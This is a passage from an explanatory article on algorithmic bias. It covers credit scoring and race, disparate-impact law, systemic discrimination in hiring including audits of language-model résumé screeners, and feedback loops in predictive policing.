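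Children's later incomes explained at most about a tenth of the effect. Children also came to resemble residents of their own race much more than those of the other race. This matters because racial gaps are much smaller in some places than in others. White people who grew up in Norfolk County, Massachusetts, repaid at similar rates to those who grew up in DuPage County, Illinois, but Black people from Norfolk were 32 percentage points more likely to avoid falling behind than Black people from DuPage.

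These results partly support a structural reading. Children don't choose where they grow up, yet their surroundings affect their credit records as adults, and those records may be entirely accurate. But the estimate of about half applies to gaps between hometowns, not to the whole gap between Black and white people. It also doesn't identify which features of a place matter, or whether an injustice produced them.

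The evidence on that question is mostly correlational. Repayment was better in counties where poorer children had more well-off friends. In a national survey, accounting for knowledge of basic finance reduced the Black–white gap in missed payments only from 18.5 to 17.7 points. Bakker and colleagues suggest that children may pick up local financial habits. They found that people who grew up where many residents fell behind on car loans were especially likely to fall behind on car loans themselves, rather than on debts in general. They also suggest that such habits could pass on the effects of past harms, such as the 1874 collapse of the Freedman's Savings Bank, which served formerly enslaved people. They describe this explanation as suggestive and leave it to future research.

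They doubt that discrimination in loan terms caused most of the early gap, because phone and utility companies generally offer everyone the same terms. That would not rule out discrimination by mortgage or car lenders, for which they cite considerable evidence, or earlier discrimination in housing or schooling, which could have shaped the places.

### Two tests of bias with opposite results

A credit score can seem biased in favor of a group or against it, depending on the comparison. To test whether a score is calibrated, researchers compare how often people with the same score later fall behind on payments. Bakker and colleagues found that among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell at least 90 days behind in the next four years. So did 54% of people from the poorest fifth of families and 43% of those from the richest fifth. By this test, the score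 is too generous to Black people and to people from poor families.

The other test, called balance, compares the earlier scores of people with the same outcome. Among people who did not fall 90 days behind between 2016 and 2020, Black people's starting scores were 75 points lower on average than white people's. By this test, scores are too low for Black people who pay their bills. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that even among 25-year-olds with spotless records before and after, Black people's scores were over 30 points lower, though the gap shrank by more than half by middle age.

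The two results can come from the same score. Here is an invented example in which 200 of 1,000 people in group A will fall behind, and 500 of 1,000 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, will pay | 720 | 320 |
| High score, will fall behind | 80 | 80 |
| Low score, will pay | 80 | 180 |
| Low score, will fall behind | 120 | 420 |
| Share of high scorers who fall behind | 10% | 20% |
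| Share of low scorers who fall behind | 60% | 70% |
| Share of payers with a low score | 10% | 36% |

At either score, people in B fall behind more often than people in A, because the score sorts people imperfectly and more people in B fall behind overall. People in B who always pay are also more than three times as likely to get a low score as people in A who always pay, because their files more often resemble those of people who don't pay.

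Correcting one problem can worsen the other. Bakker and colleagues calculate that if scores took account of what race predicts about repayment, the average Black–white gap would grow from 100 points to about 130. Scores would match later repayment better, but the scores of Black people who pay on time would fall even further behind those of white people who do. When groups repay at different rates, no imperfect score can avoid both problems, and the same is true of risk scores in general.

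An earlier version of the study, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), included the opposing results in its abstract. The May 2026 version omits them from the abstract and emphasizes missed payments and childhood, but still reports both tests.

In simulations, Blattner and Nelson found that noise alone can make a score fail the first test, even if the formula isn't slanted. When groups differ in underlying risk, noise can make people with the same score default at different rates depending on their group. A noisy score of 650 is weak evidence of a person's risk, so the people who receive it tend to default at a rate closer to their group's average than the score suggests.

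VantageScore, the company behind the score, had found no racial bias when it tested the score's calibration using the racial makeup of people's ZIP codes in place of their race. Bakker and colleagues got the same result when they used ZIP codes, and conclude that this substitution is the main reason the company found no gap. Averaging explains part of the effect. Suppose that in every area, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people with a given score fall behind. The rate will then be 58% in an area that is 80% Black and 20% white, and 50% in an area with the reverse mix, so a 14-point gap between Black and white people shrinks to an 8-point gap between the two areas.

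The two studies also reach different conclusions about remedies, but these are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Bakker and colleagues argue that changing the scoring system would do little to close gaps in access to credit, because the scores already understate the differences in repayment. In the mortgage simulation, more precise scores closed half of the racial gap in approvals. In the thin-file example, revealing each person's risk would leave B's average at 11% but let the lender approve 300 more people. Telling the lender only that a group has a higher average risk would lower the score of everyone in that group, including people who always pay.

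### Disparate-impact law

Whether a lender may use a score with such effects is partly a legal question. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait, from disparate impact, using a neutral practice that falls more heavily on one group without sufficient justification. A lender can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate. The disparate impact doctrine dates to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case about an unnecessary high-school diploma requirement.

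The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and federal rules called Regulation B implement it. For decades, the official commentary on Regulation B recognized disparate impact, giving the example of a lender that requires a minimum income for an overdraft account and so rejects more women and minority applicants. The lender could keep the requirement if it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not meet as well in a less unequal way.

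Under that test, either side could use the research on credit scores. A lender could point out that scores predict missed payments and understate the differences between groups. An applicant could reply that some rejections result from thin files, and that the lender could have used other evidence, such as rent payments, to identify more people who would repay. To win on that point, the applicant would have to show that the alternative worked as well as the scores.

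The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in a rule published in April 2026 that took effect in July. When it proposed the change in November 2025, the bureau argued that the Act bans discrimination against applicants but contains no language about the effects of a practice. The Supreme Court had relied on such language in 2015, when it held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The proposal followed an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to curb disparate-impact liability, arguing that it pushes businesses to take race into account to avoid being sued.

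The main argument on the other side is that Regulation B had long stated that Congress intended the approach in *Griggs* to apply to credit. Opponents of the new rule have sued to overturn it. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a court that reaches the question must decide for itself what the Act covers.

Intentional discrimination remains illegal under the rule, and the Fair Housing Act still applies unchanged to mortgages. States can also set stricter rules. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a rule explaining how disparate impact works under its Law Against Discrimination, which covers lending, housing and employment. A car lender there could face a state claim over a scoring practice that Regulation B no longer treats as discriminatory.

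## Hiring: how discrimination in earlier decisions shapes later ones

Managers decide who is hired, how employees are rated and who is promoted, so an employer's records partly reflect managers' opinions. A model that predicts these decisions accurately can reproduce any prejudice in them. Hiring and promotion decisions also affect people's résumés, so discrimination by one employer can influence whom the next one hires, even if the next one judges all applicants by the same standards.

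### Decisions and ratings as labels

Suppose two groups of workers perform equally well, but managers rate 60% of group A and only 45% of group B as "strong". Their company trains a model to predict which applicants would earn a strong rating. If applicants resemble current workers and their files contain enough hints about group membership, an accurate model will also favor group A. The model would still pass a test on ratings the company had set aside, because the same managers gave those ratings.

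Collecting more ratings from the same managers wouldn't help, because the model would only estimate the managers' opinions more precisely. Adding more women to the data failed to fix Suresh and Guttag's hypothetical résumé model for the same reason.

An employer could train the model on something less subjective, such as sales. That works only if everyone had the same chance to sell. If managers give the best clients to group A, its members will sell more, and even accurate sales figures will reflect the managers' favoritism. The employer also has no sales figures for people it didn't hire, much as lenders have no repayment records for people they rejected.

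### Direct and systemic discrimination

Economists usually measure direct discrimination, treating people differently because of their group when everything else the decision-maker sees is the same. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, add a way to measure how discrimination in other decisions contributes to a gap between groups. They call this contribution systemic discrimination, and total discrimination includes both.

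In their notation, slightly simplified, A(g, s) is an employer's rule. It gives the chance of a callback for an applicant from group g whose application contains the information s, such as education and work history. Direct discrimination occurs if A(white, s) and A(Black, s) differ for the same s. Total discrimination compares people with the same qualification, y:

total = average of A(white, s) for white applicants with qualification y − average of A(Black, s) for Black applicants with qualification y

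The two averages can differ because the rule differs or because equally qualified people have different information in their applications. To isolate the second cause, one applies the same rule to both groups:

systemic = average of A(white, s) for white applicants with qualification y − average of A(white, s) for Black applicants with qualification y

The rest of the total is the average direct discrimination that Black applicants with qualification y face.

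In the abstract of a 2022 version of their paper, Bohren and colleagues give the example of criminal records that differ by race because of discrimination in policing. Suppose an employer calls back 40% of applicants without a record and 10% of those with one, whatever their race. Suppose also that, among equally qualified applicants, 10% of white people and 30% of Black people have a record.

| Per 100 equally qualified applicants | White | Black |
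|---|---|---|
| Applicants without a record | 90 | 70 |
| Applicants with a record | 10 | 30 |
| Callbacks to people without a record | 36 | 28 |
| Callbacks to people with a record | 1 | 3 |
| All callbacks | 37 | 31 |

The employer treats any two people with the same record alike, so it doesn't discriminate directly. If discrimination in policing caused the difference in records, the whole gap of six percentage points is systemic.

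Suppose the employer calls back only 35% of Black applicants without a record. Black applicants then get 27.5 callbacks per 100, and the gap grows to 9.5 points, of which 6 are systemic and 3.5 are direct under the formula above. But it would be equally valid to apply the employer's rule for Black applicants to both groups, which makes 5 points systemic and 4.5 direct. Bohren and colleagues accept either split, or the average of the two. The same ambiguity arose with the 40 extra police records in the worked example, which existed only because group B had both more offenders and more patrols.

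An employer could also offset the earlier discrimination. If it called back 40% of everyone without a record, 30% of Black applicants with one, and 10% of white applicants with one, both groups would get 37 callbacks per 100. A comparison of only applicants with records would show the employer favoring Black applicants by 20 points, although equally qualified people of both races had the same chance overall.

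Systemic discrimination is narrower than structural bias because it covers only the effects of discriminatory decisions. A gap caused by an unjust school funding system, for example, would be structural even if no official treated pupils differently because of their race.

### Who counts as equally qualified

The result depends on what "equally qualified" means. Suppose an employer hires 60% of applicants who have completed an apprenticeship and 20% of those who have not, whatever their race. The firms that offer apprenticeships discriminate. Among school leavers with the same grades, they take 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. The employer then hires 40% of the white school leavers and 32% of the Black ones.

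| People compared | Gap if apprenticeships teach the skills for the job | Gap if apprenticeships teach nothing useful |
|---|---|---|
| Same résumé | 0 points | 0 points |
| Same ability to do the job now | 0 points | 8 points |
| Same school grades | 8 points | 8 points |

If apprenticeships teach nothing useful, the employer is relying on a faulty measure of ability. Bohren and colleagues call the resulting gap informational, and note that a signal that is systematically too high for one group is statistically biased. If apprenticeships do teach useful skills, the difference in ability is real, and Bohren and colleagues call the gap technological. The résumés are then accurate and the employer is choosing better workers, so the gap reflects structural bias without statistical bias. The employer's hiring figures are identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence about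 what apprentices learn.

The grades may themselves reflect discrimination in schools. One could go back further and compare all white and Black people, whatever their grades, but that would count every difference between the groups as discrimination, including any that no injustice caused. Researchers also disagree about how to treat choices that social pressure may have influenced, such as taking a job with flexible hours or not asking for a raise. Bohren and colleagues do not pick one correct starting point. Comparing people with the same current ability comes closest to disparate-impact law, while comparing people who were similar at an earlier point shows how much discrimination since then has affected their skills.

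The choice can even reverse the direction of the gap. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a nurse takes each patient's medical history, and a doctor then decides whether to recommend cancer screening. Three economists measure the racial gap in recommendations, and each is right about the comparison they make. The first gives the doctor identical files for white and Black patients and finds that the doctor recommends screening slightly more often for Black patients. The second has patients tell the nurse identical histories, but the nurse describes the white patients' histories in more serious terms, and white patients get slightly more recommendations. The third compares patients who actually have the same cancer status and finds a much larger gap in favor of white patients, because Black patients are less likely to know their family history.

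Earlier discrimination can also leave an employer with less information about one group. Bohren and colleagues tested this in an online experiment. Workers took a test, and 199 recruiters, who could see the scores, chose whom to hire. The recruiters chose 64% of the men and 36% of the women, although the two groups performed equally well. Another 501 people, acting as hiring managers, then saw a worker's score only if a recruiter had chosen that worker.

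Chicago Booth's *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination* reports that the managers hired close to half of the men with a top score but only a quarter of the women with one. Among workers with high scores, they hired men 24 percentage points more often than women. About 15 points of that gap were direct discrimination, and about 9 were systemic, arising because many of the best women had no score to show. Among low scorers, the estimated systemic part was 4 points in women's favor, though this could be chance. A missing score hides weak performance as well as strong, just as a thin credit file can hide either a safe or a risky borrower.

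### What an ordinary résumé audit can detect

The standard test for discrimination in hiring is the résumé audit, also called a correspondence study. Researchers send employers fictitious applications and randomly assign each one a name that is more common in one group than another. Because the names are assigned at random, a difference in callbacks too large to be chance must come from how employers react to the names.

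In an audit from 2001 and 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. They found no significant average gap between men and women, but some companies favored men and others favored women, and these differences offset each other in the average.

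Despite its title, "Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers" by Kline and colleagues measures direct discrimination in the sense used here. Kline and colleagues use "systemic" for discrimination by whole companies, and Bohren and colleagues object that most social scientists don't use the word that way.

An audit of this kind would find nothing wrong with the employer that treats all criminal records alike, because the researchers would give white and Black applicants matching records and so remove the difference that causes the six-point gap. An audit also can't detect the effect of recruiting by word of mouth, since the people harmed never hear about the job. Names are also an imperfect stand-in for race, because employers may infer other things from them, such as social class.

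The result also depends on which résumés the researchers send. If employers discriminate mainly against applicants without experience, an audit in which every résumé lists experience will miss most of the discrimination.

### The iterated audit

To measure the systemic part, Bohren and colleagues designed a method called an iterated audit. Researchers choose two linked decisions, such as hiring for a first job and hiring for a second, and start with people who have the same qualifications before the first decision. They then run an ordinary audit of each decision and measure how the first outcome affects a person's chances in the second. They need this last measurement to combine the two audits, because a small amount of discrimination in awarding internships could matter a great deal if employers hire only former interns, but not at all if employers ignore internships.

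The researchers tried this with entry-level sales jobs at five national automotive companies. For each job they created four applicants. Two had worked at a nearby automotive business for between six months and two years, and two had no work experience. Every applicant had a distinctively white or Black name and a phone number of their own, so the researchers could tell whom a company had called. These are the callback rates from the 1,001 applications they analyzed:

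| | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| Experience | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

Black applicants had much more trouble getting a first job, and having had one helped them considerably. This pattern is somewhat uncertain, since the difference between the racial gaps for applicants with and without a previous job was significant only at the 10% level.

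Because not every callback leads to a job offer, the researchers also surveyed 107 hiring managers in the industry. On average, the managers estimated that 55% of callbacks to people without experience lead to an offer, and 71% of callbacks to people with experience. The researchers then counted similar openings in each area and found a median of eight.

As a rough calculation, suppose everyone applies for all eight openings, employers decide independently, and anyone who gets an offer gains experience. About 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants would get a first job. If they all then applied for another eight jobs, 82% of the white applicants and 62% of the Black applicants would get at least one offer. If the Black applicants had as much experience as the white applicants but still faced the same discrimination in the second round, 71% would get an offer. The difference in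 experience therefore accounts for 9 points of the 20-point gap, and direct discrimination in the second round accounts for the other 11.

| Openings in each round | Gap in second-round offers | Direct part | Systemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 points | 6 points | 1 point |
| 8 | 20 points | 11 points | 9 points |
| 18 | 7 points | 2 points | 5 points |

This is close to the estimate by Bohren and colleagues, who found that systemic discrimination made up roughly half of the total in a typical area and was largest where the number of openings was moderate. Experience differs little between the groups when openings are very scarce, because hardly anyone of either race gets a first job, or when they are very plentiful, because almost everyone finds work eventually.

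However, the estimate of half depends on the order of the calculation. If we instead estimate how white applicants would have done with only as much experience as Black applicants, the systemic part falls from roughly 9 points to 4, because employers called back white applicants without experience almost as often as those with it.

The researchers chose these companies because an earlier audit had found the largest racial gaps in the automotive sector, so other industries may show less discrimination at both stages. The offer rates are managers' estimates, so real offers could follow a different pattern.

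### Gender and recommendation letters

Work experience is easy to describe in an audit because an applicant either has it or doesn't, but recommendation letters can differ in too many ways to test each one separately. For such cases, Bohren and colleagues use another version of the iterated audit, in which they show employers the whole letter that a person in each group would receive.

Researchers wanted to know whether people write about men and women differently, and whether this affects hiring. Real recommendation letters are hard to compare because they describe people with different careers, so the researchers asked ChatGPT to write letters for two men and two women, pairing each man with a woman who had the same education and work history. The letters for men were more formal and positive, and emphasized independence and leadership more. For instance, one man "independently spearheaded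 projects", while one woman "reliably developed and maintained software applications". Earlier studies had found similar differences in letters written by people.

The researchers then combined résumés and letters into three sets:

| Set | Applicant's name | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | Man's | Written for a man |
| B | Woman's | Written for a man, with the name and pronouns changed |
| C | Woman's | Written for a woman |

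The participants were 296 managers hiring for jobs in science and technology. Each manager read about four applicants, rated how likely they were to recommend each for the next stage, and named an hourly wage. The managers knew the applicants were fictitious but had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would use their answers to match them with similar real candidates.

Comparing A with B is an ordinary audit and measures direct discrimination. Comparing B with C measures the effect of the letters, and comparing A with C gives the sum of the two. The gaps below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean an advantage for men.

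| Comparison | Hiring likelihood | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Total (A and C) | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Systemic (B and C) | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Direct (A and B) | 0.02 | −0.11 |

The managers offered 21% more to men with letters written for men than to women with letters written for women. Direct discrimination was too small to distinguish from zero on either measure, so an ordinary audit would have suggested that these managers treated men and women equally. This may help explain why a 2023 review by Schaerer and colleagues, which Bohren and colleagues cite, found little sign of discrimination against women in recent résumé audits even though gaps persist in the labor market.

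Scoring the letters for particular kinds of language would not have revealed the problem. The researchers rated each letter on ability, leadership, independence and how much it made the applicant stand out, but these ratings explained almost none of the gap between A and C. The managers were reacting to something in the letters that the ratings didn't capture.

This is good evidence that wording can affect hiring, but weaker evidence of how much it does in practice. The researchers produced 25 letters per applicant by asking ChatGPT for more in the style of four initial examples, so some of the difference between the sets could come from quirks of those four letters rather than gender. Letters by human referees might also differ more or less than ChatGPT's do.

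### When employers know about earlier discrimination

Employers who learn that a record reflects discrimination could, in principle, make allowances for it. Bohren and colleagues tested whether they do in an experiment reported in a 2023 draft. They showed 208 hiring managers résumés based on an earlier study by Devah Pager, in which 34% of white applicants but 14% of equally qualified Black applicants advanced when they applied for an entry-level job. A third of the résumés with white names included entry-level experience. The résumés with Black names came in two sets, one that included such experience just as often and one that included it half as often.

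The managers read about Pager's findings before they rated anyone. Even so, they rated the white applicants 0.46 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than the Black applicants who had less experience. The difference in experience accounted for about 0.39 points of that gap, though this estimate was significant only at the 10% level. The remaining direct effect could easily be due to chance.

The managers may have failed to take the information into account, or they may have believed that experience teaches useful skills, which would justify preferring experienced candidates however they got their experience. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In another experiment in the draft, productivity didn't differ between groups and participants knew exactly how the signals were biased, but they corrected for only part of the bias. That supports the first explanation, though the task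 was counting zeros in a table, which is very different from hiring.

Systemic discrimination does not always account for most of a gap between groups. Bohren and colleagues cite research by Gawai and Foltz that attributes to it about two-thirds of a pay gap between US-born and foreign-born academics. But they also cite a study of evictions by Lodermeier, who found that the racial gap was probably due to direct discrimination.

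### Language models that screen résumés

Many employers now use AI to sort applications. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software almost every Fortune 500 company uses, must face a class action over alleged discrimination by race, sex and age. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) mentions the ruling and reports an ordinary résumé audit of 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026.

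The researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. They tested 13 of the models for gender discrimination in the same way, with 48,048 pairs.

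Here are the results for four of the models, in percentage points. Positive numbers favor white or male applicants.

| Model | White–Black gap | Male–female gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | no clear gap | no clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, favored white applicants by about as much as the large employers that Kline and colleagues audited. Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black applicants, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of those nine results were weak enough that they could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Of the 12 newer models in the gender test, ten favored women and two showed no clear gap.

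Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed how they train models to behave after 2023, and that these changes first reversed the bias and then reduced it. Their audit can't confirm the cause, and because it included only one model from 2023, it provides little evidence about how other models of that time behaved. The differences among newer models are better established, and they appear even between models from the same company. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favor of Black applicants, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B had no clear racial gap.

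The models also saw only the employer, job title, location and date of each advertisement, and the wording of a full advertisement may matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six models that anyone can download. The models gave women lower scores when an advertisement stressed qualities such as independence and drive, and wording that emphasized cooperation partly reversed this. Wording that subtly signaled exclusion lowered the scores of non-white candidates by much more. The main cause was an explicit label of the candidate's group, which résumés seldom carry, so the effects could be smaller in ordinary use.

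Both studies test direct discrimination. GPT-5.4-mini passed the name test, but a model can ignore names and still prefer applicants with more experience or more enthusiastic letters. If it followed the callback rule for criminal records, it would produce the same six-point gap as the human employer. To measure this indirect discrimination, auditors would have to give the model résumés that differ as those of equally qualified people do in practice, as Bohren and colleagues did with the letters.

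## How decisions change the data collected next

Discrimination by one employer can affect what the next employer sees, and an organization's decisions can also affect its own later data. A bank learns about repayment only from people it approved, and police discover some crimes only where they patrol. If the organization bases its next decisions on those data, an early error can persist or grow in what researchers call a feedback loop.

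### Two districts with equal crime

Districts A and B each have 100 offenses a day, mostly minor ones such as drug possession. By chance, police start with 52 recorded offenses in A and 50 in B. They have one patrol, which goes each day to the district with more recorded crime and sees 5 of the 100 offenses there. Only those 5 go into the records.

| | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share of records |
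|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 52 | 50 | 51% |
| After 1 day | 57 | 50 | 53% |
| After 10 days | 102 | 50 | 67% |
| After 30 days | 202 | 50 | 80% |
| After 100 days | 552 | 50 | 92% |

A has half of the crime but ends up with 92% of the records because the patrol never goes to B. Every record is correct, but the table would look the same if B had 200 offenses a day, since no officer is there to see them. Collecting more data makes the bias larger here, whereas it left the bias unchanged in the earlier worked example.

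Calls from victims weaken the effect, because people can call no matter where the patrol is. Suppose residents of each district report another 20 offenses a day. After 100 days, police have 2,552 records in A and 2,050 in B, so A's share is 55% instead of 92%. The patrol still goes to A every day because A has more records. If police instead divided the patrol's time in proportion to the records, each district would eventually get about half.

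Residents' calls also introduce errors. Suppose A's residents trust the police less and report only 10 offenses a day, while B's residents still report 20. On the first day, B's total passes A's, 70 records to 67, so the patrol moves to B and stays there. After 100 days, B has 71% of the records, although the two areas still have equal crime.

Errors like this could matter a great deal, because most recorded crime starts with a call. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures that victims and witnesses account for around 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene for about 6%. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) reviews evidence on who reports crimes. In a British study, unemployed and low-income people were less likely to do so. In a study of 26 large American cities, having 10% more police officers per resident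 was associated with a 1.5% higher reporting rate for household thefts, so calls may not be entirely independent of policing.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only victims' reports. Two prediction methods both flagged fewer places in districts where victims seldom reported crime, whatever the true crime rate. Police can look for such districts by comparing each one's reports with those of similar districts, but *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) cautions that an unusual pattern doesn't show how much crime went unreported.

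### The urn model

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyze a similar case mathematically, using an urn that holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day, someone draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, another ball of the same color goes in. The patrol therefore visits each district in proportion to its recorded crimes, rather than always going to the district with more of them.

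When crime is equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value, not necessarily one half, that depends on the starting records and on luck in the early rounds. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 52 red and 50 black, the final share of red will usually be between 41% and 61%. A long history of records makes the final share more predictable, but it also preserves any error in those records.

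When crime differs even slightly, the split no longer settles at a random value. Suppose the patrol finds a crime on 10% of its visits to A and 11% of its visits to B. A fair division would send it to B about 52% of the time. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run it goes only to B. On average,

new records in B ÷ new records in A = (old records in B ÷ old records in A) × (11% ÷ 10%)

If B has twice as many records as A, it gets twice as many visits and so 2.2 times as many new records. These widen B's lead, which increases its visits again.

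Reaching the long-run outcome can take a very long time, however. If each district starts with 100 records, B would typically have only about 70% of the records after 1.3 million recorded crimes. The loop is faster when old records drop out of the data, as they do in PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each record a 1% chance of removal per round, using estimates of drug crime in two parts of Oakland, California. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the part with more drug crime, although it had only 57% of the two parts' total.

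Accurate reports from residents nearly solve the problem in this model. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the formula gives the busier part of Oakland about 60% of the patrols, close to the correct 57%. But this result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate.

Ensign and colleagues also found a way to stop the loop without relying on reports. If the patrol spends 90% of its days in A and 10% in B, police discard 90% of what it finds in A and 10% of what it finds in B, which cancels the effect of the extra visits. This works only if a visit is equally likely to uncover a given crime in either district.

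### The Oakland simulation

The data for those simulations came from an earlier demonstration. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to the Oakland police's records of drug crime. The algorithm gives each small area of a city a constant background rate of crime. For each recent crime there, it adds a boost that fades over time. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and the company's founders described it as race-neutral.

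To check the police records, Lum and Isaac combined 2011 data from the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a survey Zilka and colleagues also used, with a synthetic population (an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics). They estimated that people used drugs at roughly the same rate across the city. Drug arrests, however, were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

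Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to Black residents' neighborhoods at about twice the rate of white residents', and to those of other groups at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across groups. The algorithm was only reproducing a pattern already in the police records, so this result involves no feedback.

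The second part of the study assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data used for later predictions. The gap between the predicted crime rates in the targeted places and elsewhere then kept widening. The patrols were hypothetical. Oakland's police considered PredPol but turned it down, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*.

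Critics objected that a map of where drug users live is a poor guide to where drug offenses occur, because people don't always use drugs at home. Lum's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written for HRDAG, the human rights group where she worked, replies that most drug use seems to happen indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs. It adds that selling is less likely to happen near home, but about 65% of the Oakland incidents were for possession.

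This only partly answers the objection. People may use drugs away from home, such as in a nightclub, and officers can see drugs on a street more easily than in a house. If people in one area use drugs outdoors more often, patrols will find more there even if total use is the same. Lum's other reply is stronger because the feedback result doesn't depend on the map. Even if police started with representative records, those records would become unrepresentative once officers found more crime wherever the algorithm sent them.

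PredPol also said that it did not predict drug crime, though Isaac quotes an email in which the company's lobbyist told San Francisco police that it did. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because a health survey could provide an independent estimate of it. But feedback is probably stronger for drug crime than for burglary, because drug arrests depend so heavily on patrols.

The feedback loop doesn't always shift patrols in the same direction. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions, comparing PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot policing, an older practice that sends patrols where recent crime is densest. Relative to crime, patrols became more unequal between neighborhoods over time in all eight runs with PredPol and in six of the eight with hot-spot maps based on the past month. PredPol still produced more equal patrols on average. When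 the data included all types of crime, its patrols mostly drifted toward white neighborhoods, but with aggravated assaults alone they drifted toward Black ones. The simulation treats recorded crime as all crime and gives every neighborhood the same reporting rate, so it cannot show which neighborhoods real police would patrol disproportionately.

### Field evidence

Simulations have to assume how officers will behave, but Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used real arrests from an experiment in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, 500 feet on each side, to patrol when they had time. Either PredPol's algorithm or a crime analyst chose the boxes. The researchers picked between the two maps at random, and the officers didn't know which they had.

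| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino share | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| White share | 13.8% | 13.4% |

These are totals for the three divisions, adjusted because one division had fewer days with the algorithm's map. The differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Arrests within the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, from 169 to 326. The algorithm's boxes also had much more reported crime, and arrests per reported crime were similar or lower. But 169 arrests are too few for a precise comparison by race. In the Southwest division, Black people accounted for 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. That difference could be chance, since the true change could be anything from a 4-point fall to a 17-point rise. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the divisions as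 a whole than about the places the algorithm picked.

Comparing the two maps tests whether the algorithm added to racial disparity, not whether disparity already existed. If officers were twice as likely to arrest a Black person as a white person who behaved the same way, whichever map they had, the two columns would still match. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

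The experiment was also a weak test of feedback. The maps alternated at random, so crimes that police recorded on the algorithm's days could influence the analyst's later choices, and vice versa. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Its data came mostly from victims' reports, so patrols influenced the data less than they would have for drug crime. The researchers warn that the results might be worse with data on arrests or on offenses where officers have more discretion. Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version that two of the three researchers were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

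Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied the boxes in a large, unnamed American jurisdiction. In November 2019, its police added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes that PredPol used to choose boxes. PredPol kept calculating boxes based on the old list of crimes but no longer sent them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare boxes on the officers' maps with similar boxes that the officers never saw.

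Serious property and violent crime was nearly 30% lower in the boxes on the maps, with a confidence interval from almost no reduction to a reduction of about 60%. Recorded traffic incidents may have risen, though the evidence for this was weaker. A rise would make sense because police usually discover those incidents themselves.

If patrols deter crime, the two-district example can turn out differently. Suppose residents report 20% of offenses, the patrol sees another 5%, and its presence cuts offenses from 100 to 70. On the first day, the patrol goes to A, which gains 17.5 records on average, while B gains 20. B moves slightly ahead, so the patrol goes there next. It then alternates between the districts, and their records stay nearly equal. Feedback can therefore keep the records balanced when patrols deter crimes that victims would have reported, but it can widen the gap when patrols mainly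 uncover offenses that nobody would have reported.

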